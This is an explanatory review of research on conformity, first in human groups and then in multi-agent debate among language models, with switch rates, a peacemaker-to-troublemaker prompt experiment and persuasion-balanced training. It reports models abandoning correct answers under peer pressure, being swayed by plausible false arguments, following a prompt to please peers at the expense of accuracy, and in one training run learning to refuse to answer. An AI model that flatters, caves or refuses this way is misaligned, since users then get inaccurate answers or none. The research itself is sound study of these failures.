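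Anonymity made surprisingly little difference. Perhaps most of the influence was informational, or perhaps people kept going along with others out of habit, even in the booth, where it no longer served a purpose.

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, writing an answer down before hearing the others sharply reduced conformity, even when participants knew they would throw the paper away. This supports the private first round that many AI deliberations already use. But the participants had nearly always seen the right answer for themselves, and writing down a wrong answer would presumably make people just as likely to stick to it.

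### When seeing other people's estimates helps

Most real questions are harder than comparing lines, and other people's answers then carry useful information. Whether a group gains from sharing them is a different matter from whether its members do. For numerical estimates $x_i$ with average $\bar{x}$, and a true value $T$, the two are related by

$$(T-\bar{x})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (T-x_i)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

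The group's error equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the estimates. Suppose the true value is 120 and three people guess 60, 100 and 170, which average 110. They then see each other's guesses and move to 102, 110 and 118. Each guess is now closer to the truth, but the average is still 110. An outsider who looks at the new guesses would wrongly conclude that the answer lies between 102 and 118.

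Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found roughly this pattern in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They split 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles, and asked them questions such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for each good estimate. Between rounds, students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending on the question.

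When students saw others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's error hardly changed. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, yet these students became more confident than those who hadn't seen others' answers. By the equation above, a narrower range with the same group error means that the typical student's estimate improved. The people harmed are those who rely on the group and take its agreement or confidence as a sign of accuracy.

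One small improvement came about almost by accident. The typical first guess for the murder question was too low, but a few students guessed so high that the ordinary average was 838, when the true number was 198. Seeing this inflated average pulled the low guesses up toward the truth. Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's error with logarithms to stop a few huge guesses from dominating.

Other researchers were skeptical. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2014) called the result surprising, because earlier work had found that feedback about others' estimates or arguments improved accuracy. Becker, Brackbill and Centola then ran a much larger online experiment, with 1,360 people in groups of 40, reported in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). Everyone made an estimate and revised it twice. In decentralized networks, everyone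 had the same small number of neighbors and saw those neighbors' average estimate. In centralized networks, one person was connected to everybody else. A control group saw no information about other people's estimates.

The average estimate became more accurate in the decentralized networks. People whose first estimates were good revised them less, so the group's average moved toward their estimates. This is the favorable case in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, where the best estimators are the most stubborn. In a centralized network, the average moved toward the estimate of the person at the center of the network, which helped or hurt accuracy depending on how good that estimate was.

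Network shape can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, since Lorenz's groups had no central member either. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reanalyzed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on the combination of centralization and the spread of first estimates. A design that improves the answer to one question can therefore worsen the answer to another. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) adds that informal discussion behaves like a centralized network, presumably because a few people do most of the talking.

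Rewards also affect how much people conform. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) reports an experiment in which people paid for their own accuracy moved toward the group's average, and the group became less accurate. People paid for the accuracy of the group's answer kept more diverse views, and their groups did better. Deutsch and Gerard's theater tickets, also a group reward, increased conformity instead, but their teams won by having few individual errors, so a member gained nothing by contributing a different view. Advice to reward the group is therefore too vague to be useful unless it specifies how the group is scored.

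### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

If one dissenter can free others from a majority, a group without a dissenter could appoint one. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an appointed dissenter would work as well as a sincere one. In an experiment that Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes, participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each favored a low award and learned that two others agreed. A third person either agreed too or argued for a high award. This dissenter was either sincere or, as the participants knew, playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. All the arguments were scripted, and the dissenter's were the same in both cases.

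Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more support for the view they already held, while the sincere dissenter led them to consider more sides of the question. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then counted and rated the solutions that people proposed. They tested devil's advocates whose real opinion matched the role, contradicted it, or was unknown, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three.

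Since the words were the same, the difference must have come from what listeners believed about the speaker. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere opponent might change their mind, and might also be right.

A group that can't find a sincere dissenter may still benefit from appointing a devil's advocate. A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who heard no opposition.

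Dissent can also help when the dissenter is wrong. In 2006 the psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. They used a hidden profile, in which each member's own information favored the wrong candidate and the group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew. Garold Stasser and William Titus had found in the 1980s that groups tend to spend their time on facts everyone already knows. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference almost never chose the best candidate. Groups that began with different preferences chose the best candidate more often, even if all those preferences were wrong, and more often still if one member had favored the best candidate from the start.

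It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. The groups that began in disagreement did better mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. They were also somewhat less biased in which facts they brought up. So the disagreement helped by getting members to share information, and a group whose members all hold the same facts would have less to gain from it.

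### What conflict costs

These experiments mostly involve strangers who meet for an hour or so. Studies of working teams, whose members have to keep cooperating after they disagree, are less encouraging. They usually distinguish task conflict (disagreement about the work) from relationship conflict (personal friction). In the 1990s many researchers and management textbooks concluded that relationship conflict harms teams and task conflict can help them.

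De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, combined 30 studies and found that teams with more task or relationship conflict performed worse. In 2012, Frank de Wit and two colleagues combined 116 studies and found almost no negative link between task conflict and performance (also reported as a chapter of de Wit, 2013, *The paradox of intragroup conflict*). The newest analysis, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026), found a result for task conflict between the earlier two. The table gives the average correlations with team performance. Process conflict means disputes about who should do what.

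| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Task conflict | Relationship conflict | Process conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 30 studies | −0.23 | −0.22 | Not covered |
| de Wit | 116 studies | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 268 samples | −0.09 | −0.28 | −0.33 |

The average correlation for task conflict is a poor guide to any particular team, since Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80% of settings. The analyses also differ on which teams task conflict harms. De Wit found a slightly positive link among top management teams (0.09) and a negative one among other teams (−0.21), but the newer data showed no noticeable difference between the two groups. De Dreu and Weingart found almost no harm in teams doing routine production work, while Yuan and colleagues found that such teams suffered most.

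All three agree that task conflict looks worse where it goes together with relationship conflict. In De Dreu and Weingart's data, the correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.35 in studies where the two kinds of conflict were closely linked and −0.10 in the others. When researchers' questionnaires asked about debates and discussions instead of conflicts and disagreements, task conflict overlapped less with relationship conflict and had a more positive link to performance. Some of the dispute about whether task conflict helps may therefore come from the different terms researchers use for it.

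De Dreu and Weingart's studies measured conflict without creating it, so they can't show whether conflict made teams perform worse or poor performance gave teams more to argue about. But there is some experimental evidence that hostility itself does damage. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 1998 experiment by Peter Carnevale and Tahira Probst, in which people who expected a hostile negotiation solved problems less flexibly and creatively than people who expected a cooperative one.

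### What may carry over to AI agents

An AI agent has no social standing to lose. It won't have to socialize with the majority afterward, and it won't remember having disagreed unless someone gives it a record of the discussion. On this view, normative influence should disappear and only informational influence should remain.

But a language model learns from text written by people who can lose standing, and who often defer to majorities, experts and bosses. Training on human ratings may add to this deference, as Du and colleagues suspected. A model could pick up the behavior without the motive, a little like Deutsch and Gerard's participants in their booths. Researchers could test this by telling agents that nobody will see their answers. If the agents then conform less, imitation of people's fear of disapproval might fully explain their conformity, though the fear itself can't.

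Agents that learn deference from people may also defer too much to other agents. Three opponents in Asch's experiments were at least separate observers, but three copies of one model may deserve little more weight than one because their errors are correlated.

Becker's result depends on good estimators being harder to sway, and there is less reason to expect this among copies. People differ in what they know, and those with more knowledge often have reason to be confident. Copies that receive the same question know the same things, and their first answers differ largely by chance. The copy that gets the right answer might be harder to sway because its reasoning is more coherent, but someone would have to measure that. Schulz-Hardt's result is also more likely to apply to agents that have read different files.

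Appointed dissent might work better with agents than with people, because a developer can assign the role privately, so the other agents see only the argument and have no reason to discount it. However, when Qian assigned the role privately, the other agents rarely changed their answers. The instruction to dissent could also stop an agent from conceding when it loses the argument, and willingness to concede was part of what made Nemeth's sincere dissenters worth arguing with.

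Insults presumably don't distress agents the way they distress people, but agents can still spend their messages answering them. Their training data also includes many human quarrels, which they may imitate. Cause and effect is easier to establish with agents than with people, because researchers can start the same agents from the same answers many times, add a hostile agent to half of the runs, and compare the results.

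## Experiments on why agents change their answers

An agent may switch to a colleague's answer because the colleague's argument convinced it, because it gave in to a majority, or because its answers vary from one try to the next and it would have switched anyway. A record of the answers looks the same in all three cases. Telling them apart requires comparing the agent's answers with those it gives when it has no colleagues.

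Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, made this comparison with five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The copies first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from law to physics, without seeing each other's work. They disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, and each copy then answered 1,040 of those again under three conditions. In the first, it saw only its own earlier answer and an instruction to reconsider. In the second, it also saw the other four copies' answers, and in the third, it saw their reasoning as well. Each copy started every condition from its own first answer, with no memory of the other conditions.

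Five agents each answered 1,040 questions, giving 5,200 cases. In 37.0% of them, the agent changed its answer with no peers present, which the paper calls instability. In the remaining 3,277 cases, the agent kept its answer when alone. In 29.3% of these, it switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers, which the paper counts as conformity. In another 487, it kept its answer after seeing only the peers' answers but switched to a peer's answer when it also saw their reasoning. These cases are the experiment's closest measure of persuasion.

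Without the condition in which agents worked alone, conformity would have looked much more common. Agents that saw the others' answers changed their own in 46.9% of cases. In more than half of those cases, the same agent also changed its answer when alone, though not always to the same answer.

The labels are only a rough guide to why agents switched. An agent might see another agent's answer, check an option it had overlooked, and work out for itself that the option is right, but the switch would still be labeled conformity. The labels also depend partly on chance, because each agent reconsidered alone only once per question, and an agent that kept its answer on that attempt might have changed it on another.

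The wording of the request matters too. In Hao and colleagues' test on a separate set of science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider, perhaps because a request to reconsider implies that something is wrong. Models also differ. When alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer in 12% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 74%. Seeing the other agents' answers seems to have made Qwen3-Plus less likely to change its own, as its rate fell to 48%.

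### Corrections, new errors and sideways moves

A change can correct an error, introduce one, or replace one wrong answer with another. The GPT-4o agents did a good deal of each.

| When the agent changed its answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1,923 | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| After seeing answers (conformity) | 960 | 31% | 36% | 33% |
| Only after seeing reasoning | 487 | 34% | 30% | 36% |

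The last row doesn't show that arguments are a worse guide than bare answers. The agents that held out for reasoning did worst, but they had already resisted twice, and by then many of the agents that were ready to accept a correction had dropped out of the comparison.

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) separates two rates that are easy to confuse with these shares: the chance $a$ that an agent which starts out right ends up wrong, and the chance $c$ that an agent which starts out wrong ends up right. If an agent is right at first with probability $p$, its accuracy changes by

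$$(1-p)\,c - p\,a.$$

Among the GPT-4o agents that had kept their answers when alone, conformity led 20.1% of the right ones to a wrong answer and 19.3% of the wrong ones to the right answer. Conformity still raised accuracy by nearly 2 points, but only because more than half of these agents started out wrong. At the same two rates, agents that started out right 70% of the time would lose about 8 points. (The rates would probably change as well, since a right agent would then have more allies.)

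When an agent was wrong, none of its colleagues had the right answer in 49% of cases, and most of them had it in only 11%. When at least one colleague was right, the wrong agent adopted the right answer 38% of the time.

To test the effect of correct colleagues directly, Hao et al. made up the colleagues' answers to 250 questions that an agent had initially answered wrong and on which it kept its answer when alone. The agent ended up right 5.6% of the time when none of its four colleagues was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were. It saw no reasoning, so it had little to go on except how many colleagues gave each answer. Relying on that count makes sense if colleagues make errors independently, but copies of one model usually don't.

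The unaltered groups also include many agents in the same position as Agents 1 and 2 in the database case, who are right and have one ally among four colleagues. GPT-4o agents in this position switched from the right answer to a colleague's wrong one 42% of the time when they saw only answers, and 61% of the time when they also saw reasoning. Right agents with no ally did so 68% and 96% of the time, respectively. So if Agent 2 gives in, Agent 1 becomes much more likely to follow, which is how a conformity cascade would start. But seeing reasoning also made wrong agents with one ally more likely to adopt a colleague's right answer, from 48% of the time without reasoning to 73% with it.

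Agents 3, 4 and 5 have a different problem because they are in a majority that is wrong. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) measured how often agents leave such a majority. The agents solved logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The agents had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements, and they discussed one character at a time, usually in teams of three.

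Agents that started in a correct majority were still right after the discussion more than 97% of the time. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents reached the right answer 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini agents 30.0%, and agents using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 3.6%. Wu and colleagues attribute the low figures to majority pressure. However, an agent that shares the majority's mistake may be unable to see it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

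### From individual answers to the group's answer

On the questions where the GPT-4o agents disagreed, 42.2% of individual answers were right after agents reconsidered alone and 45.9% after they saw each other's reasoning. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, compared with 76.2% for a vote on the first answers. Each condition's majority was right on 107 questions that the other's got wrong. Discussion also used 57% more tokens than solitary reconsideration. Tokens are the units of text that developers usually pay for when they use a model.

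An agent that joins a correct majority raises average individual accuracy without changing the group's vote. If three of five agents are right and the other two switch to the correct answer, individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the group's answer stays the same.

Discussion can also make a team's vote less accurate. Wynn and colleagues compared votes before and after discussion in ten teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama and Mistral. Discussion lowered the accuracy of all ten teams on common-sense questions but raised the accuracy of six on school arithmetic. The largest loss was on general knowledge questions, where the accuracy of a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%.

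In one example from the study, GPT-4o-mini correctly calculates a 25% chance that two rolls of a die are both even. After reading the other agents' responses, it treats the second roll as if the die had one fewer even number and gets 16.67%. It may have picked up the mistake from another agent, but the study did not test agents reconsidering alone, so it doesn't show how many of these errors would have happened anyway.

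*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared discussion with self-correction, in which agents work alone, and self-correction did much better for one model. With teams of ten Ministral agents, only self-correction solved 33.3% of a set of hard arithmetic problems, while only discussion solved 5.7%. In 56 of the 100 problems that only self-correction solved, most of the team had the right answer in the first round of discussion, but the team's final answer was wrong.

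The logic puzzles are the main evidence on the other side. The share of puzzles that a team solved completely rose from 17% before discussion to 69% after with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight. Discussion may not account for all of these large gains. The procedure led the agents through each puzzle one character at a time, which could help a lone agent too, and a stronger model could break ties. Agents can also check a proposed solution against every statement in the puzzle, so a right agent may convince a wrong one more easily than on a general knowledge question.

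### Arguments, repetition and explanations after the fact

Agents usually give reasons when they change their answers, but they may decide before they reason. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small models, two of them fairly recent (Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B). They interrupted agents that had just read their colleagues' messages and forced them to answer before writing any reasoning. When an agent later changed its answer, the forced answer already matched the new one 48.5% to 65.4% of the time, depending on the model. For changes agents made when reconsidering alone, the range was 12.6% to 35.4%.

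So the reasoning in a transcript is often a poor record of why an agent switched. But an agent that decided early wasn't necessarily conforming, because it had already read the other agents' arguments. In the Qwen model, those arguments had about twice as much influence as the bare answers.

A bad argument can also change an agent's answer. Hao and colleagues picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it a wrong answer from a single peer. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when it came with no explanation. This rose to 78% when the peer added a paragraph of filler saying only that the choice was reasonable and fit the question, and to 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument.

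DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the same wrong answers 20% of the time when they came with no justification, 12% with the filler and 37% with the false argument. This is how one would hope an agent responds to empty justification, but GPT-4o did not respond this way. False arguments misled both models and Qwen3-Plus more than anything else did, so an agent that changes its answer only when given reasons can still be misled by bad ones.

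Some of what looks like deference to colleagues happens without any colleagues. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, showed six small and mostly old models a wrong answer stated six times, without saying who had stated it. The models gave up 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when the instruction only told them to double-check. Attributing the statements to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Most of the effect therefore occurs without anyone to conform to, and these models seem to treat any confident statement they are shown as evidence.

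### Speaking at once and speaking in turn

How readily an agent yields can also depend on when it first hears from the others. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, gave three models 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models chose among five verdicts and discussed each dilemma until they agreed or reached the limit of four rounds. These dilemmas have no answer key, so a changed verdict can't be counted as a correction or an error.

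When two models gave their verdicts simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of dilemmas with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%. But when the models took turns, GPT-4.1 immediately agreed with Claude nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first, while Claude immediately agreed with GPT-4.1 only about 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 went first.

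To separate the two tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model in which the log-odds of an agent giving verdict $v$ are

$$b_v + \alpha s_v + \gamma_{\text{prev}}\, n_v^{\text{prev}} + \gamma_{\text{within}}\, n_v^{\text{within}}.$$

The term $b_v$ covers the model's general preference for that verdict and the nature of the dilemma, and $s_v$ is 1 if the agent gave the same verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The two counts $n_v$ are how often other agents gave that verdict in earlier rounds and earlier in the current round. So $\alpha$ measures inertia and each $\gamma$ measures conformity. The table converts the estimates into probabilities for a verdict the agent would otherwise give half the time.

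| Model | If it gave the verdict in the previous round | If another agent has just given the verdict in this round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 84% |

Another agent's verdict from an earlier round had little influence on GPT-4.1 and none on Gemini. It raised Claude's probability to about 60%, so earlier rounds influenced Claude more than the current one did.

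GPT-4.1 had both the strongest inertia and the strongest conformity within a round, which is hard to explain with a single scale of readiness to yield. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as inert as GPT-4.1 but tended to avoid the verdict it had just heard. GPT-4.1's readiness to yield apparently depended on whether it had already committed to an answer. Deutsch and Gerard's participants likewise conformed less after writing down an answer. A private first round would therefore protect GPT-4.1 from the first speaker's influence, but it would also make a bad first answer harder to correct.

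### What newer models do

Most of these results come from GPT-4o and models of a similar age, answering multiple-choice questions over one or a few rounds. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six much newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it favored. For example, GPT-6 Luna's favorite word for the "____ destruction of the rainforest" was "relentless". The models then chose between words after reading that other participants had all picked the less favored one.

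If the model sometimes used this word itself, the word's share of the choices rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 points with ten. The first five participants accounted for most of the increase. If the word gave the sentence a largely different meaning, its share hardly changed, even with ten. So these models, unlike many of Asch's participants, did not follow a majority whose answer was far off.

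This is only partly reassuring. Swapping one suitable word for another does little harm, but agents that work together mostly disagree about answers that look plausible, as Wednesday does in the database case. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group could lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps, though they didn't test this. The recent models in Qian's experiments rarely changed position, but they were asked about matters of opinion.

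In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) confronted 12 models with seven colleagues who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if they reasoned step by step first. A single ally sharply reduced conformity among people in Asch's experiments, but a correct ally from the same group as the majority made no clear difference to the models. Meaningless group labels did affect how often they conformed. Models assigned to a "Group Blue" followed a wrong Blue majority 16.4% of the time and a wrong Green one 4.2% of the time.

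Batra and colleagues came closest to repeating the comparison between discussion and solitary reconsideration, using groups of three agents. Discussion improved on a vote over the first answers by about one percentage point in two models and by no clear amount in the third. Compared with solitary reconsideration, it made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common. After twelve rounds of discussion on questions they had disagreed on, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents working alone. However, these models were small, and the tests of stronger models used a much simpler task than a discussion in which agents give reasons.

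### Telling agents to resist

To keep GPT-4o agents from giving in too easily, Hao and colleagues instructed them not to change an answer merely because others had chosen differently. They told each agent to switch only if it could identify a concrete reason why its first answer was wrong and the alternative was better.

The researchers first gave this instruction to agents that had started with the right answer, had kept it when alone, and seemed most likely to give in to the group. Accuracy among these agents rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. But the researchers needed an answer key to identify these agents, and a real group wouldn't have one.

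So they also selected agents without it, taking the 20% of cases in which the agent seemed most likely to adopt a colleague's answer. The instruction reduced switches from right to wrong by 1.4 percentage points, switches from wrong to right by 2.1 points, and switches between wrong answers by 5.5 points. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

Any general instruction to resist peers has the same problem, because it protects agents that are right but also makes agents that are wrong less likely to correct their answers. In the formula for the change in accuracy, resistance lowers both $a$ and $c$, so the result depends on which falls more and on how many agents were right at the start. Predicting which agents will switch doesn't solve this, because the researchers' statistical model predicted switches fairly well but was much worse at predicting which ones would do harm.

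The instruction asked for concrete reasons, which ought to separate good switches from bad ones. But the agents in this test saw only their colleagues' answers, so they had to come up with any reasons themselves. The instruction might work better for agents that can read each other's arguments, if they can tell a sound argument from a plausible false one.

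## Experiments that make agents yield more or less, by instruction and by training

When Hao and colleagues told agents to resist their peers, the agents made fewer bad switches but also fewer good ones. They tested one instruction at one strength. Other researchers have varied agents' agreeableness over a wide range, and some have retrained the models. Their results bear on whether yielding too much and yielding too little are opposite ends of one scale.

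### From troublemaker to peacemaker

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, wrote eight instructions for agents, ranging from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker", and tested them in many combinations. The agents ran on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B and discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds in groups of two or three. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects.

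Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. It covers only the questions on which the agents' first answers differ and at least one agent is right. If $D$ is the number of those questions, and $S$ is the number on which every agent ends up with the right answer, the rate is

$$1 - \frac{S}{D}.$$

Pairs that tossed a coin to settle every dispute in which one agent was right would have a collapse rate of 50%. Pairs with no instruction about agreeableness had rates of 80% to 86% on CommonsenseQA and 55% to 63% on MMLU-Pro. These figures don't separate pairs that settled on the wrong answer from pairs that stayed divided.

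Groups of three did better, with rates of 43% to 52% on CommonsenseQA. Adding a judge lowered the rate for pairs to between 36% and 41%, but part of that drop is automatic because a judge always picks an answer, so the group can't end up divided.

To find out why agents gave up right answers, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the transcripts and score, from 0 to 100, how much each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself. In the CommonsenseQA discussions, this score correlated at 0.902 with how often agents abandoned right answers during a disagreement. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents who go from right to wrong tend to do so through superficial agreement. But they had told GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so switching alone was likely to raise an agent's score. The correlation also compares rates across different set-ups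 and can't show what caused any particular switch.

The troublemaker instruction is milder than its name suggests. It tells the agent to put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing, and not to adjust its views just to please others. The peacemaker instruction tells the agent that its primary goal is to please the other agents, even if that makes it less accurate. None of the eight instructions tells an agent to oppose anyone, so the experiment covers the range from independence to flattery but not the excessive opposition that Liang and colleagues had tried.

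Flattery lowered accuracy. Pairs of Qwen agents answered 81.98% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly when both were peacemakers, their worst result, and 83.87% with their best combination of instructions. The gap between the best and worst combinations reached 5.9 points on MMLU-Pro.

Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers because, they say, the best groups balanced independence and cooperation. Their figures support this only weakly. On the 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions they used, the best-instructed Qwen pair got three more right than a Qwen pair with no instruction. The best pairing of a Qwen agent with a Llama agent gained 13 questions, but both agents were troublemakers. These pairs were the best of 45 and 81 combinations respectively, and picking the best of so many usually produces a small gain by chance. A mix of peacemakers and troublemakers did score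 highest in groups of two Qwen agents and one Llama agent.

A single Qwen agent got 85.5%, better than these pairs did under any instructions. Adding a third Qwen agent, with no special instruction, brought the group up to 85.6%. So telling agents to be agreeable can make a group worse, but telling them to be independent did little for models that were already fairly independent by default. Giving the same eight levels to a judge barely changed accuracy.

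### Agreeing a set percentage of the time

In an earlier experiment, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (*Should we be going MAD?*, 2023) told agents that they "should agree with the other agents X% of the time" and varied X from 0 to 100. Their agents ran mostly on GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

The effect depended on the type of discussion. On 376 questions from US medical licensing exams, a high agreement percentage improved Liang and colleagues' design, in which one agent is told to disagree, by about 15%. It improved Du and colleagues' design by about 5% and barely changed the results of a third. On a larger set of medical questions, setting agreement to 90% moved Liang's design from the worst of the methods tested to the best.

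This is weaker evidence for agreeableness than it looks, because the design started out with too little of it. Without the new instruction, the final answers were less accurate on average than the first agent's opening answers. Smit and colleagues attribute this to the second agent, which contradicted the first even when the first was right. Telling the second agent to agree 90% of the time largely cancelled its original instructions.

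The pattern reversed on a set of 50 arithmetic problems that Liang and colleagues wrote so that the intuitive answer is wrong, and strong disagreement did best. Contradicting the first answer helps if that answer is usually wrong but does harm otherwise. The best percentage therefore depends on how often the first answer is right, which an agent facing a new question doesn't know. On the database question, the first answers of three of the five agents are wrong, but the agents can't tell that from the question.

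An agent given a percentage also knows how often to agree but not when. If it followed the number and ignored the content, it would agree equally often with right and wrong answers. The best percentage didn't always carry over between models. It worked for GPT-4 but not for Mixtral 8x7B.

### Tone without revision

Some instructions change what agents say without changing their answers, as the friendly and hostile instructions did in Qian's discussions of opinion questions. Even the hostile instructions mostly produced qualified agreement. In pairs running on the same model, 71% of hostile replies leaned toward agreement and 12% toward disagreement. In pairs of models from different developers, 44% of hostile replies leaned toward disagreement. Only 9 of 7,797 replies disagreed strongly. When another model labeled a sample of the replies without seeing the agents' own labels, it chose the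 same label 82% to 92% of the time, so the instructions changed what the agents wrote as well as how they labeled it.

Qian also checked whether the agents were wavering without showing it, using two models whose answer probabilities could be read, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. When a colleague pushed back, the probability of the agent's existing answer rose by 3 percentage points in Qwen and fell by 1.3 in Inkling. But Qwen's support for its own earlier explanation weakened. In 46 of 55 cases, its most likely rating of that explanation was "completely agree" after it read meaningless filler but "mostly agree" after it read the colleague's argument.

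Voicing disagreement and being willing to revise are therefore separate settings. A group may want a lot of both, because objections give the other agents something to check and revisions let an agent correct its own mistakes. In the database case, Agent 2 should object immediately that Tuesday's changes are missing, but give up its answer as soon as someone shows that Wednesday's copy contains them. A hostile tone might produce the objection, but Qian's results, which come only from opinion questions, give little reason to expect it to change how readily the agent revises. The peacemaker instruction combines the two settings by telling the agent to voice agreement and to adjust its views.

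### Training a model to resist and to accept

An instruction to yield more or less applies whether the agent is right or wrong. In training, researchers know the right answers, so they can reward an agent for holding out when it is right and giving way when it is wrong. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) did this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, with a method they call persuasion-balanced training.

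In the first step, two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discussed trivia questions. Each model first answered without seeing the other's answer, because otherwise the second model usually adopted the first one's answer, even if it would have answered differently alone. The models then alternated for up to four turns in total. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, each following a different instruction. A persuading model was told to argue from logic, emotion or credibility, and a responding model was told to be accepting or resistant. Every reply led to further replies, so each question produced a tree of possible conversations.

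The researchers then scored each reply $y$ by

$$s(y) = c(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y'),$$

where $c(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over the replies that directly follow it. In one of their examples, an agent suggests Paul McCartney and the other insists on Shirley Bassey, who is the right answer. That reply earns one point for being right and two more because it leads to two other right answers. An agent that simply wrote "I disagree" could also score well if the conversation later reached the right answer.

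Next, they paired alternative replies to the same message, kept only the pairs with different answers, and marked the higher-scoring reply as better. In some pairs, an agent rightly refused to change its answer, and in others, it rightly accepted a correction. Refusals were more common, so the researchers discarded some to make the numbers equal. They then trained models to prefer the better reply in each pair. For comparison, they trained other copies only on the refusals or only on the acceptances.

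The test used new trivia conversations. In half of them, the model had the right answer and a colleague offered a wrong one; in the other half, the colleague was right. The table shows how often each model ended up with the right answer.

| Training | Mistral-7B, was right | Mistral-7B, was wrong | Llama-3.1-8B, was right | Llama-3.1-8B, was wrong | Llama-3.1-70B, was right | Llama-3.1-70B, was wrong |
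|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 66% | 27% | 59% | 55% | 62% |
| Accept only | 21% | 63% | 28% | 57% | 42% | 66% |
| Resist only | 65% | 22% | 55% | 19% | 51% | 14% |
| Both | 53% | 59% | 62% | 60% | 80% | 69% |

As the single-scale view predicts, training the two smaller models only to resist made them keep more of their right answers and accept far fewer corrections. The largest model got worse at both keeping right answers and accepting corrections, partly because in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer. Training only to accept made the largest model more open to corrections and easier to mislead, but had little effect on the other two.

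The effects of balanced training are hard to place on a single scale from yielding to stubborn. Llama-3.1-70B kept its right answers much more often and also accepted more corrections. The 8B model became far harder to mislead but no harder to correct. Mistral lost 6 points in openness to correction and gained 28 in resistance. A model can evidently learn to resist bad persuasion without becoming more stubborn, at least on trivia.

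The balanced version of the largest model also kept its accuracy when a user challenged it without giving a reason. Before training, the model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% when the user expressed doubt and then asked "Are you sure?" After training, it went from 73.2% to 73.4%.

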